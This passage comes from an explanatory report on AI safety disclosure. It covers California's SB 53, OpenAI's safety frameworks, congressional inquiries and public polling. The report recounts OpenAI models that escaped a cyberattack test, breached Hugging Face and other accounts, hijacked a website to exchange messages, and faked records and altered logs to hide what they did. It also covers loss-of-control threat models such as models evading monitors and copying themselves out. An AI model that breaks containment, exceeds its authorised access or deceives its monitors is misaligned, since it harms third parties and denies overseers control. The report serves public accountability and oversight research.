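That criticism is hard to answer, because a framework informs the public only if people can rely on its words, and OpenAI announced the narrower reading in the same document that reported on the first model to benefit from it. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule all along, and the rule makes some sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to sabotage anything.

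A court could still rule for either side. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also tend to read penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies when a company may have broken a rule it wrote itself.

OpenAI also needed its claim about autonomy to be true, but there was little evidence for it. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

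The system card has evidence for both sides. US government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions.

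OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. On cybersecurity, it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that rating. On autonomy, it also lacked a good test, but relied on the lack of evidence that the model was capable enough. Applying the same caution to both would have meant putting the safeguards in place. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the framework's wording, but it handled the uncertainty less carefully than the word "precautionary" in its card suggests.

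The complaint came up again in July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the models involved "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. That was a good question about the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, but the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. It does show why the safeguards mattered, and how quickly an argument that a model isn't capable enough to need them can become outdated.

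### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as the framework that SB 53 requires. The older Preparedness Framework remained in use, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The Preparedness Framework contains some of OpenAI's most specific promises, such as halting further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework contains neither that promise nor the rule about misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability that caused the February dispute. If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the new framework, the company can break its strictest promises without breaking that duty, a consequence it did not spell out. A regulator might disagree, since OpenAI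 wrote that the two documents "together" describe its practices.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow the new framework too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the complaint, which concerned the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. This time the argument was about what OpenAI had published:

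1. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise the results of its risk assessments at release.
2. OpenAI's framework has four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and uses numbered tiers to rate them.
3. The system cards for the three releases have no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.
4. OpenAI therefore broke the law with each release.

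OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed to its investment in evaluations, its system cards and its safety frameworks, and said the new framework explained how its existing practices fit the regulations. It did not explain to Fortune why the tiers were missing.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI more room than step 2 suggests. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than promising to rate every model in every category. The framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considered its approach to that risk too new. It defines three for loss of control, but describes them as "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself. OpenAI can also say that it never promised to print a tier number in a system card.

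The missing tier for cyberattacks is mostly a labeling issue. The new framework's Tier 2 uses nearly the same words as the old High level, and Tier 3 closely matches Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Readers could work out the tier by comparing the two frameworks, so a penalty for omitting it would not protect anyone.

The complaint is much stronger on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of this risk, without the qualification it attached to the tiers. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of assessments done under their frameworks. OpenAI therefore either assessed the risk and should have published a summary, with or without a tier, or failed to do what its framework describes.

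The Midas Project also argued that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI could not rely on the older ratings for that risk as it could for cyberattacks. This slightly overstates the gap, because OpenAI does use the framework to assess whether a model could automate AI research, which is part of the same risk. But Tier 2 for loss of control also describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning, and a score for research ability does not measure that.

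OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. A company could base a summary of loss-of-control risk on this result. But Sol was one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, so readers still can't tell from the comparison whether the remaining risk is low.

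OpenAI might also answer that the results are in another document. Its framework distinguishes the system cards it publishes at launch from a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with California's transparency report. If OpenAI had published such a report for each model, with an assessment of loss of control, the most serious part of the complaint would fail. A report that only regulators could read would not satisfy SB 53. Fortune found no published tiers for any of the three releases, and OpenAI's statement did not direct readers to another report.

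The fine could be up to $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or up to $12 million if it counted each missing category separately. Either amount would be small for OpenAI, but the first court to decide such a case would also have to decide how closely a report must follow the framework behind it, and that ruling would matter to every large developer.

Johnston called the first alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". In his summary, the law requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. The two complaints suggest that even this can be difficult when a company has written its plan in general terms and must apply it to a model it wants to release.

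### Whether California has acted

In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Bonta said in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office was then investigating sexualised images made with Grok, a matter unrelated to safety reports.

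The attack on Hugging Face prompted more direct action against OpenAI. At the end of September, Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of a formal investigation. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), also said the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, which could include SB 53.

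On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites those two older laws, not SB 53. Plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over breaches of other statutes, so the caption does not rule out an argument based on SB 53. But nuisance law lets the state seek an order to stop dangerous conduct, and such an order probably matters more to Bonta than a fine of $1 million.

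The suit resembles the Midas Project's complaints in one respect. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control. A company's published safety claims can therefore be used as evidence against it under consumer law, even where no AI statute applies. Companies that publish a lot face this risk, but they can reduce it by making sure their claims are true.

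Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

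These remain allegations, and most concern how OpenAI tested its models, not what it published about them. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 or Astra, so no judge had yet considered OpenAI's interpretation of its own frameworks.

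## Whether disclosure should wait for a public release

SB 53 makes a developer's report due when it deploys a model, and most critics of late reports had the same deadline in mind. Zach Stein-Perlman thought this was the wrong moment. Criticising the parliamentarians' letter to Google, he argued that companies should share information about their models' capabilities, but that most of the risk comes from internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff and systems use a model. If he was right, even a full report on release day comes after the most dangerous period has begun. His argument was mostly theoretical in 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had hacked another company.

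### The case for disclosing earlier

METR set out the main worry in January 2025 in the essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. An AI agent working inside a company might sabotage research, copy itself off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. It might do some of this during training, too early for tests scheduled just before release to help. METR wanted developers of powerful AI to take strong precautions long before release, just as researchers must with dangerous pathogens in the laboratory. It also objected that companies developing models in secret expose the public to risk without its knowledge or consent.

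The premise that most risk is internal is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless someone steals the model, so the risk of misuse mostly begins at release. The risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes begins when the developer gives it tools and a task. People who worry mainly about misuse can therefore accept the release date as a deadline for disclosure, but those more worried about losing control of AI have good reason to want information sooner.

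A release-day deadline also raised worries that staff would rush evaluations and neglect safety work. For example, they might spend the week before a launch writing up a model they already considered fairly safe instead of improving the monitoring of a more capable one.

A company that uses its tests to decide whether to release a model needs the results before release anyway. A release-day deadline adds only the time it takes to write them up, and a company that runs short of time can postpone the launch. The deadline would cause rushed tests mainly at companies that had planned to finish testing after release, which critics suspected Google of doing.

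### Why critics concentrated on releases

The letter's supporters replied that Google had promised openness about external deployments but not internal ones, so they could hold it to account only for the external ones. They also thought some transparency was better than none.

This reply understates what the companies had promised. They agreed in the Seoul commitments to assess risks throughout a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training", and the promise of public transparency applies to those assessments too. Critics could also have asked Google about the months before March 2025, but this would probably have achieved little, because "as appropriate" lets the company decide when an early assessment is needed.

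A more practical reason to focus on releases is that outsiders can see them. Anyone could count the days from 25 March 2025, when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, until a report appeared, but people outside Google could not tell when its engineers had started using the model. Without inspectors or whistleblowers, a promise to report on internal use is much harder to check.

### What companies could share before and during training

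Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, took the neglected part of the Seoul text and asked what a company could disclose to carry it out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concentrated on the period before a large training run. He proposed that companies share the following, either publicly or with trusted bodies such as their home governments:

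- when training should begin and end, and how much computation it should take
- what kind of data the model will learn from, including any biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it might approach a danger threshold
- how the company will watch for unexpected abilities during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and how the company protects them
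- who will test the model, and how many weeks or months they will have

The last item would have addressed much of the parliamentarians' complaint. Google would have had to say, before it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it planned to involve UK AISI and how long the institute would have for testing. Outside testers could also have used the dates to keep staff available.

Belfield argued that the extra work would be small, because a company planning an expensive training run already has this information. Secrecy is a greater difficulty, because competitors could use training dates to guess when a model would launch, and attackers could use a description of a company's security to find its weaknesses. Belfield suggested that a company publish only whether its security met its commitments and give governments the details. On the commercial questions, he mostly set out the benefits and drawbacks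 without weighing them, which leaves companies and governments to argue over the most contested items.

He also hoped that readers could check the figures against each other. If a company predicted a modest model but planned an enormous training run, governments would know to ask why. This check looks weaker now that companies can advance the frontier with smaller training runs than outsiders expected, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July 2026, people most wanted to know what the finished model did, which they couldn't learn from a forecast made before training.

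### What OpenAI disclosed, and to whom

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had reduced their usual refusals to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks, and they had got out of the test environment. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype "never intended for public release", which it had since deactivated. The models had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

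That update was seven bullet points long. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Hugging Face's 23-page report, published at the same time, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to say more. On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of an outside investigation. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, drew on these documents in a letter to OpenAI. Casar (2026) wrote that agents had first breached the company's internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations had continued. OpenAI's first public statement therefore came eight weeks after the first breach and more than three weeks after the first of those warnings.

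OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. They could therefore say much more about the models' conduct than about the company's.

OpenAI also privately worked with Hugging Face, notified the owners of the other accounts, and reported the software flaw to the vendor. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. However, Casar complained that OpenAI's written answer to Congress named no agency.

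Another incident stayed secret for longer. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it to exchange messages. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, quotes Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier "but kept it under wraps".

### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), though they are less certain than Snow was.

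Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm that did not occur here. The fourth applies when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would attack a real company, so the incident arguably falls outside that exclusion.

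When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that some had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, which makes the condition about deception much easier to satisfy. The condition about catastrophic risk remains the most doubtful. Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with little financial damage and no injuries was far from a mass-casualty event. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, later wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The Office of Emergency Services did not publicly change its position after the investigation. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

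SB 53 does cover internal use. The provision, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, and that legislators also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the earlier version, Californians might have learned something about OpenAI's internal models even if none of them had attacked anyone.

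### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress then asked OpenAI for much of what the law had not required. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing on 3 August, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, Casar and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions and asked it to publish its logs of the incident.

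Several questions in the letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), concerned internal deployment in general, which a safety report published at release need not cover. The members asked whether OpenAI was using the same models internally for other purposes, how it had rated them under its Preparedness Framework, and which safeguards that rating required. They also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to a government, an affected company or the public.

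OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It referred the members to a conference talk, its blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software vendor. On 2 September Casar called the answer "insufficient". OpenAI had not released the logs, given the models' ratings, or said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. It had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them.

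OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold the logs, since they could show someone else how to repeat the attack. That reason doesn't apply to a count of earlier incidents or the date of a risk rating.

Casar had also written to Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside companies in three incidents that it failed to detect for months. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Representative Casar's office, reports that he found Anthropic's answer insufficient too, mainly because it did not address the question about internally deployed models exceeding their limits. Anthropic publishes some of the longest safety reports in the industry, so detailed reporting when a model is released does not guarantee that a company will be open about what happens before then.

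The senators' questions followed within days. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat from Connecticut, asked OpenAI on 9 September for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" internally. He also asked when the company learned that its agents were using outside websites and why it had not disclosed this.

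The next day Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless that OpenAI kept testing after it detected the behaviour. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. A spokesperson responded to both senators by saying OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

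Most of these members could do little if OpenAI declined to answer. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, and that Casar's request for public hearings depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. Hawley was in a stronger position because he belonged to the majority and led a subcommittee. Irwin reported in early September, two months before the midterm elections, that no committee seemed to be preparing a hearing.

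Congress also needed company staff who were willing to speak, since outsiders can't observe internal deployment. In a letter at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI, which had fired safety researchers, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

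### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, while Casar was waiting for his answer, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor unreleased models for serious incidents and maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

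OpenAI's request met some suspicion because the company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. For *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the new rules would push costs onto smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules and warned Newsom that young companies often could not afford to comply.

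The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against the proposal. SB 53's existing revenue test could exempt most of the start-ups Kimura worried about. He also accepted that OpenAI might gain an advantage from protections that the public needs. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who in February had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

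A better criticism is that OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. The definition covers conduct that could get past another party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits, but the hijacking of the German website might not if the agents used it only to leave messages. A breach confined to OpenAI's own systems would not fit. Arnold and Llerena wanted developers to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, since a government that hears only about harmful cases learns about the danger too late to prevent them.

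### Four possible triggers

Legislators could require disclosure when a company releases a model, when it starts using one internally, when a model crosses a capability threshold, or when something goes wrong. The table shows estimates of what each rule would have revealed in three of the disputed cases.

| Trigger | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | The models in the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
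| Public release | Test results on 25 March 2025, or an admission that Google had not finished testing | Test results on 14 April 2025, if the rule covered lesser models | A report on GPT-5.6 Sol; nothing on the prototype |
| Internal use | The same information, before the public had access | Test results before the launch, probably unremarkable | The prototype's existence, its safeguards and how OpenAI monitored it, possibly before the attack |
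| Capability threshold | The result on cyberattacks, if the rule used Google's alert threshold; otherwise nothing | Probably nothing | The models' cybersecurity ratings, possibly only after the attack |
| Incident | No known incident to report | No known incident to report | The breach of 26 May, if the rule did not require harm and OpenAI had noticed it |

The prototype is the best evidence for Stein-Perlman's view. OpenAI never meant to release it, so a rule tied to release would not have required the company to publish anything about it, however dangerous it was. But the same rule would have worked well for GPT-4.1, because the main worry about that model was how readily it would help outside users with harmful requests. An incident rule or a capability threshold would probably have revealed nothing about this.

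A capability threshold seems the most logical trigger for disclosure, since it would concentrate reports on the most dangerous models, but someone has to test a model to learn that it has crossed one. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking ability, so a report based on that test could only have come after the attack. Companies also set their own thresholds and judge the results themselves, and outsiders may disagree, as METR did with Anthropic over automated research.

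Incident reports contain evidence of what a model did in practice, which is more persuasive than a forecast. But they depend on the company noticing and admitting the incident. A developer that monitors its models badly will have less to report than a careful one. Anthropic took months to detect its three cases. Arnold and Llerena also observe that companies that volunteer information currently attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. They suggest that governments let companies report anonymously and in aggregate, so that a company is not punished for finding its own mistakes.

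If internal use triggered disclosure, developers would have to report on every new version they train and try out, and they do this so often that nobody could usefully read all the reports. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether testing a model counts as using it. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on all of a company's most capable unreleased models. METR has supported this approach because it removes the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. Periodic reports would answer the objections about hurried tests and wasted staff time better than moving the release deadline back by a month.

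Periodic reports can also be slow. Under a three-month schedule, a company could have waited until late August to report the breach of 26 May, a month after OpenAI told the public about the attack that followed. Arnold and Llerena would therefore add a brief notice soon after an incident, with details to follow once the company had dealt with it. California requires a company to send a summary of any assessment it makes of internal risk, so a company that does less assessment has less to report. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum standards for these assessments.

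## What the reactions show about public expectations

Critics of missing safety reports often claim to speak for the public. In a statement that PauseAI UK published with the letter to Google, Baroness Chakrabarti said the public "has a right to know how these powerful systems are tested". Such complaints alone do not show that the public expects companies to publish safety reports. "Expect" can mean predicting that a company will publish a report or believing that it ought to. A person can believe a company ought to publish one without predicting that it will, and the evidence for each kind of expectation is different.

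Only people who follow safety reports have much basis for predicting whether a new model will come with one. Reece, an OpenAI customer, already thought system cards were "fascinating". He was used to seeing them, so he noticed that GPT-4.1 didn't have one, which he found "a little concerning".

Most other people probably expected little of the companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Neither result concerns safety reports, but people with so little trust were unlikely to be surprised when a company didn't publish one.

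The distinction affects how to interpret a lack of criticism. Predictions change with experience, so if companies stopped publishing safety reports, even specialists would eventually stop being surprised, and launches without reports would draw fewer complaints. The drop in complaints would not mean that people had come to find the practice acceptable.

### From the critics to the public

The argument that the public believes companies ought to publish has three steps:

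1. People objected when companies released models without safety reports.
2. Those people speak for the wider public.
3. The public therefore believes that companies ought to publish safety reports.

The first step is well documented. One test of the second is whether the critics would have objected even if the public had been indifferent, and most probably would have. Researchers at rival companies read safety reports as part of their work. Reporters look for experts to quote, and when Nolan and Kahn first wrote about Gemini 2.5 Pro, they quoted an Oxford professor and a think-tank adviser but no ordinary users.

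The parliamentarians' letter began with a campaign group whose volunteers emailed their MPs, and the group gave the text exclusively to TIME before publishing it. A small, determined group can get a letter signed and into the news even when few others have heard of the issue. The 14 MPs who signed made up about 2% of the House of Commons. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many MPs the volunteers contacted, and an MP who didn't sign may have disagreed or never read the email.

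Politicians have some reason to avoid unpopular causes, so signatures from more than ten parties suggest that they saw little risk in supporting this one. But the signatures are weak evidence of what the public expects, because politicians can also safely support something that voters have never thought about. The 2026 letters from members of Congress are even weaker evidence, because they followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's models rather than a missing report.

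Critics can also speak for the public by defending its interests. A doctor who complains about unpublished drug trials may be acting in patients' interests without having asked them what they think. Chakrabarti's statement is a claim of this kind, since people can have a right to information they have never asked for. If she is correct, companies ought to publish safety reports regardless of what the polls show. But the number of people who objected adds little to that argument and can't show what everyone else believes.

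### What pollsters have asked

Polls provide more direct evidence, but most ask about testing, which a company can do without publishing anything. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey on who should test AI systems before release. The AI Policy Institute's poll *AI Toplines* (2026) asked voters whether government review should be compulsory. In Britain, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, covered the powers regulators should have. In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute described a later poll on safety before release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is the closest to the disputes because it asked about publishing test results.

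| Subject | Poll | Date and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Who should test AI systems before release? (more than one answer allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Compulsory review | AIPI | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Should government safety review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
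| Independent standards | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Power to stop a product | Ada Lovelace Institute | October–November 2024, 3,513 UK residents | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product? | Important 88% |
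| Proof of safety | Parker | Late 2025, 1,928 UK adults | Should AI products wait until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down"? | Agree 89% |
| Publication | Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Should companies have to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |

Some of these organisations have an interest in the answers. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and Parker used her institute's results to argue that AI should be "safe before sale". Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to lead in AI, so it arguably has the opposite interest. Verasight sponsored its own poll.

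Sponsor bias is unlikely to explain the majorities, because Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in the issue, found more support for independent standards than AIPI found for compulsory review. Support also crosses party lines. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports on a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% voluntary. In the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety-Test AI*, 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported a proposal from Donald Trump's White House to evaluate AI before release, and 5% opposed it.

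Wording makes a considerable difference. When AIPI asked the same voters whether losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address, and gave no opposing argument, 84% agreed. Support for government testing of AI models was 59% when the question included critics' warnings about government influence and slower development. The two questions cover different things, so wording can't explain the whole gap, but people clearly agree more readily with a worry than with a policy whose drawbacks they have just read.

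The order of questions can also influence the answers. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release. It had just asked the same people whether AI might be used to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users.

General worry about AI does not show that people support safety reports. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control a priority. Labow's summary does not cover testing or publication. Someone who wants AI to slow down may see a safety report as a step in that direction, or as paperwork that makes a fast release look respectable.

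Polls about AI "transparency" may measure demand for something other than safety reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 62% of people in Britain thought AI decisions should always come with an explanation. They were thinking of decisions that affect people's lives, and a safety report would not tell a benefits claimant why a computer had rejected an application. Parker reports that 85% supported transparency about AI's negative effects on society, including those on communities and the environment. Most of the disputed reports would hardly have covered these effects.

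The British survey also asked about four powers for the government or regulators, including the power to get safety information from developers. More than 75% of respondents thought it "very important" that public authorities have such powers. A company could satisfy the demand for safety information with a confidential report that the public might never see.

British demand for AI regulation had grown before the 2025 disputes. In 2022–23, 62% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. By autumn 2024, several months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure had risen to 72%. Critics of that release therefore did not create the demand, though they may have added to it.

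### How firm the support for publication is

Verasight found that 55% of adults were strongly in favour of publication and another 34% were in favour. This support may be less decisive than it looks, because the published answers include no "not sure" option and the question leaves out drawbacks such as delays or the risk of helping someone misuse a model.

Other answers in the same poll suggest that many people had not thought much about the subject. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. If Verasight had offered a "not sure" option in its question about publication, and all 56% had chosen it instead of supporting the rule, support would have fallen from 89% to 33%, still three times the 11% who were opposed. The real effect would almost certainly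 have been smaller. The poll is good evidence that few Americans object to compulsory publication, but it doesn't show how many care about it.

The poll also does not settle most of the disputes. People could support publication and still agree with Google that a company may wait for the production version, because the question included no deadline. They could also agree with OpenAI that GPT-4.1 was not one of the company's "most powerful" systems. The poll is more relevant to Llama 4, because its question was about the results of safety tests, and Meta had described its weapons tests without giving any results.

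*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) surveyed AI users on a related subject, system prompts. It found that 89% wanted some transparency, but only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. Asked when they would like to see the information, 60% chose the first time they used a system and 55% chose when it was updated. If people feel the same way about safety reports, they would want at least a summary on the day of release, when the first users arrive. That assumption is far from certain, because a system prompt is a set of instructions and reveals little about how a company tested its model.

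Nearly three-quarters of the same users accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, yet most still wanted some disclosure. They seem to favor a report with sensitive details removed over full publication or no publication.

### Whether anyone reads the reports

None of these polls asked people whether they had heard of or read a system card, but indirect evidence suggests that few have. A survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that public knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep". Most people said they had at least a basic understanding, but few claimed advanced knowledge.

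*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from interviews with 21 American users of generative AI. The researchers recruited participants without mentioning security or privacy, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about them. Information about security and privacy rarely influenced which tool participants chose. Fourteen had relied mainly on popularity, and ten of those took it as a sign that a tool protected its users better. One participant reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that if something went wrong for them, "everybody else will have a problem, too".

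Popularity is a poor measure of the risks a safety report covers. A popular product may have fewer obvious faults, because many people would have noticed them, but its popularity is not evidence of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. When people judge safety by popularity, the largest companies also have the least reason to worry about losing customers over a missing report.

The interviews included only a few people, most of them frequent users, and focused more on security and privacy than on catastrophic risk. Still, people who seldom looked for information about their own data probably would not study a company's tests for weapons-related risks. Cao and colleagues also note that companies write model cards and system cards mainly for experts.

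Ordinary readers may prefer a document much shorter than a full safety report. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a brief card about the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. Of the 105 ordinary people in the study, 70% strongly preferred the card. Developers and compliance specialists also preferred it, but by a smaller margin. A company that wanted to inform its users could put a page of findings at the front of a 90-page report.

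The long version can be useful to the public even if few people read it. Few people read company accounts, but investors and journalists do, and everyone else hears about it when the figures look wrong. Similarly, The Information's readers learned from its coverage that xAI had exceeded its own limit on dishonesty, and didn't need to open the documents that proved it. People can therefore reasonably want companies to publish reports that they don't intend to read themselves.

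### Whether people stopped using the models

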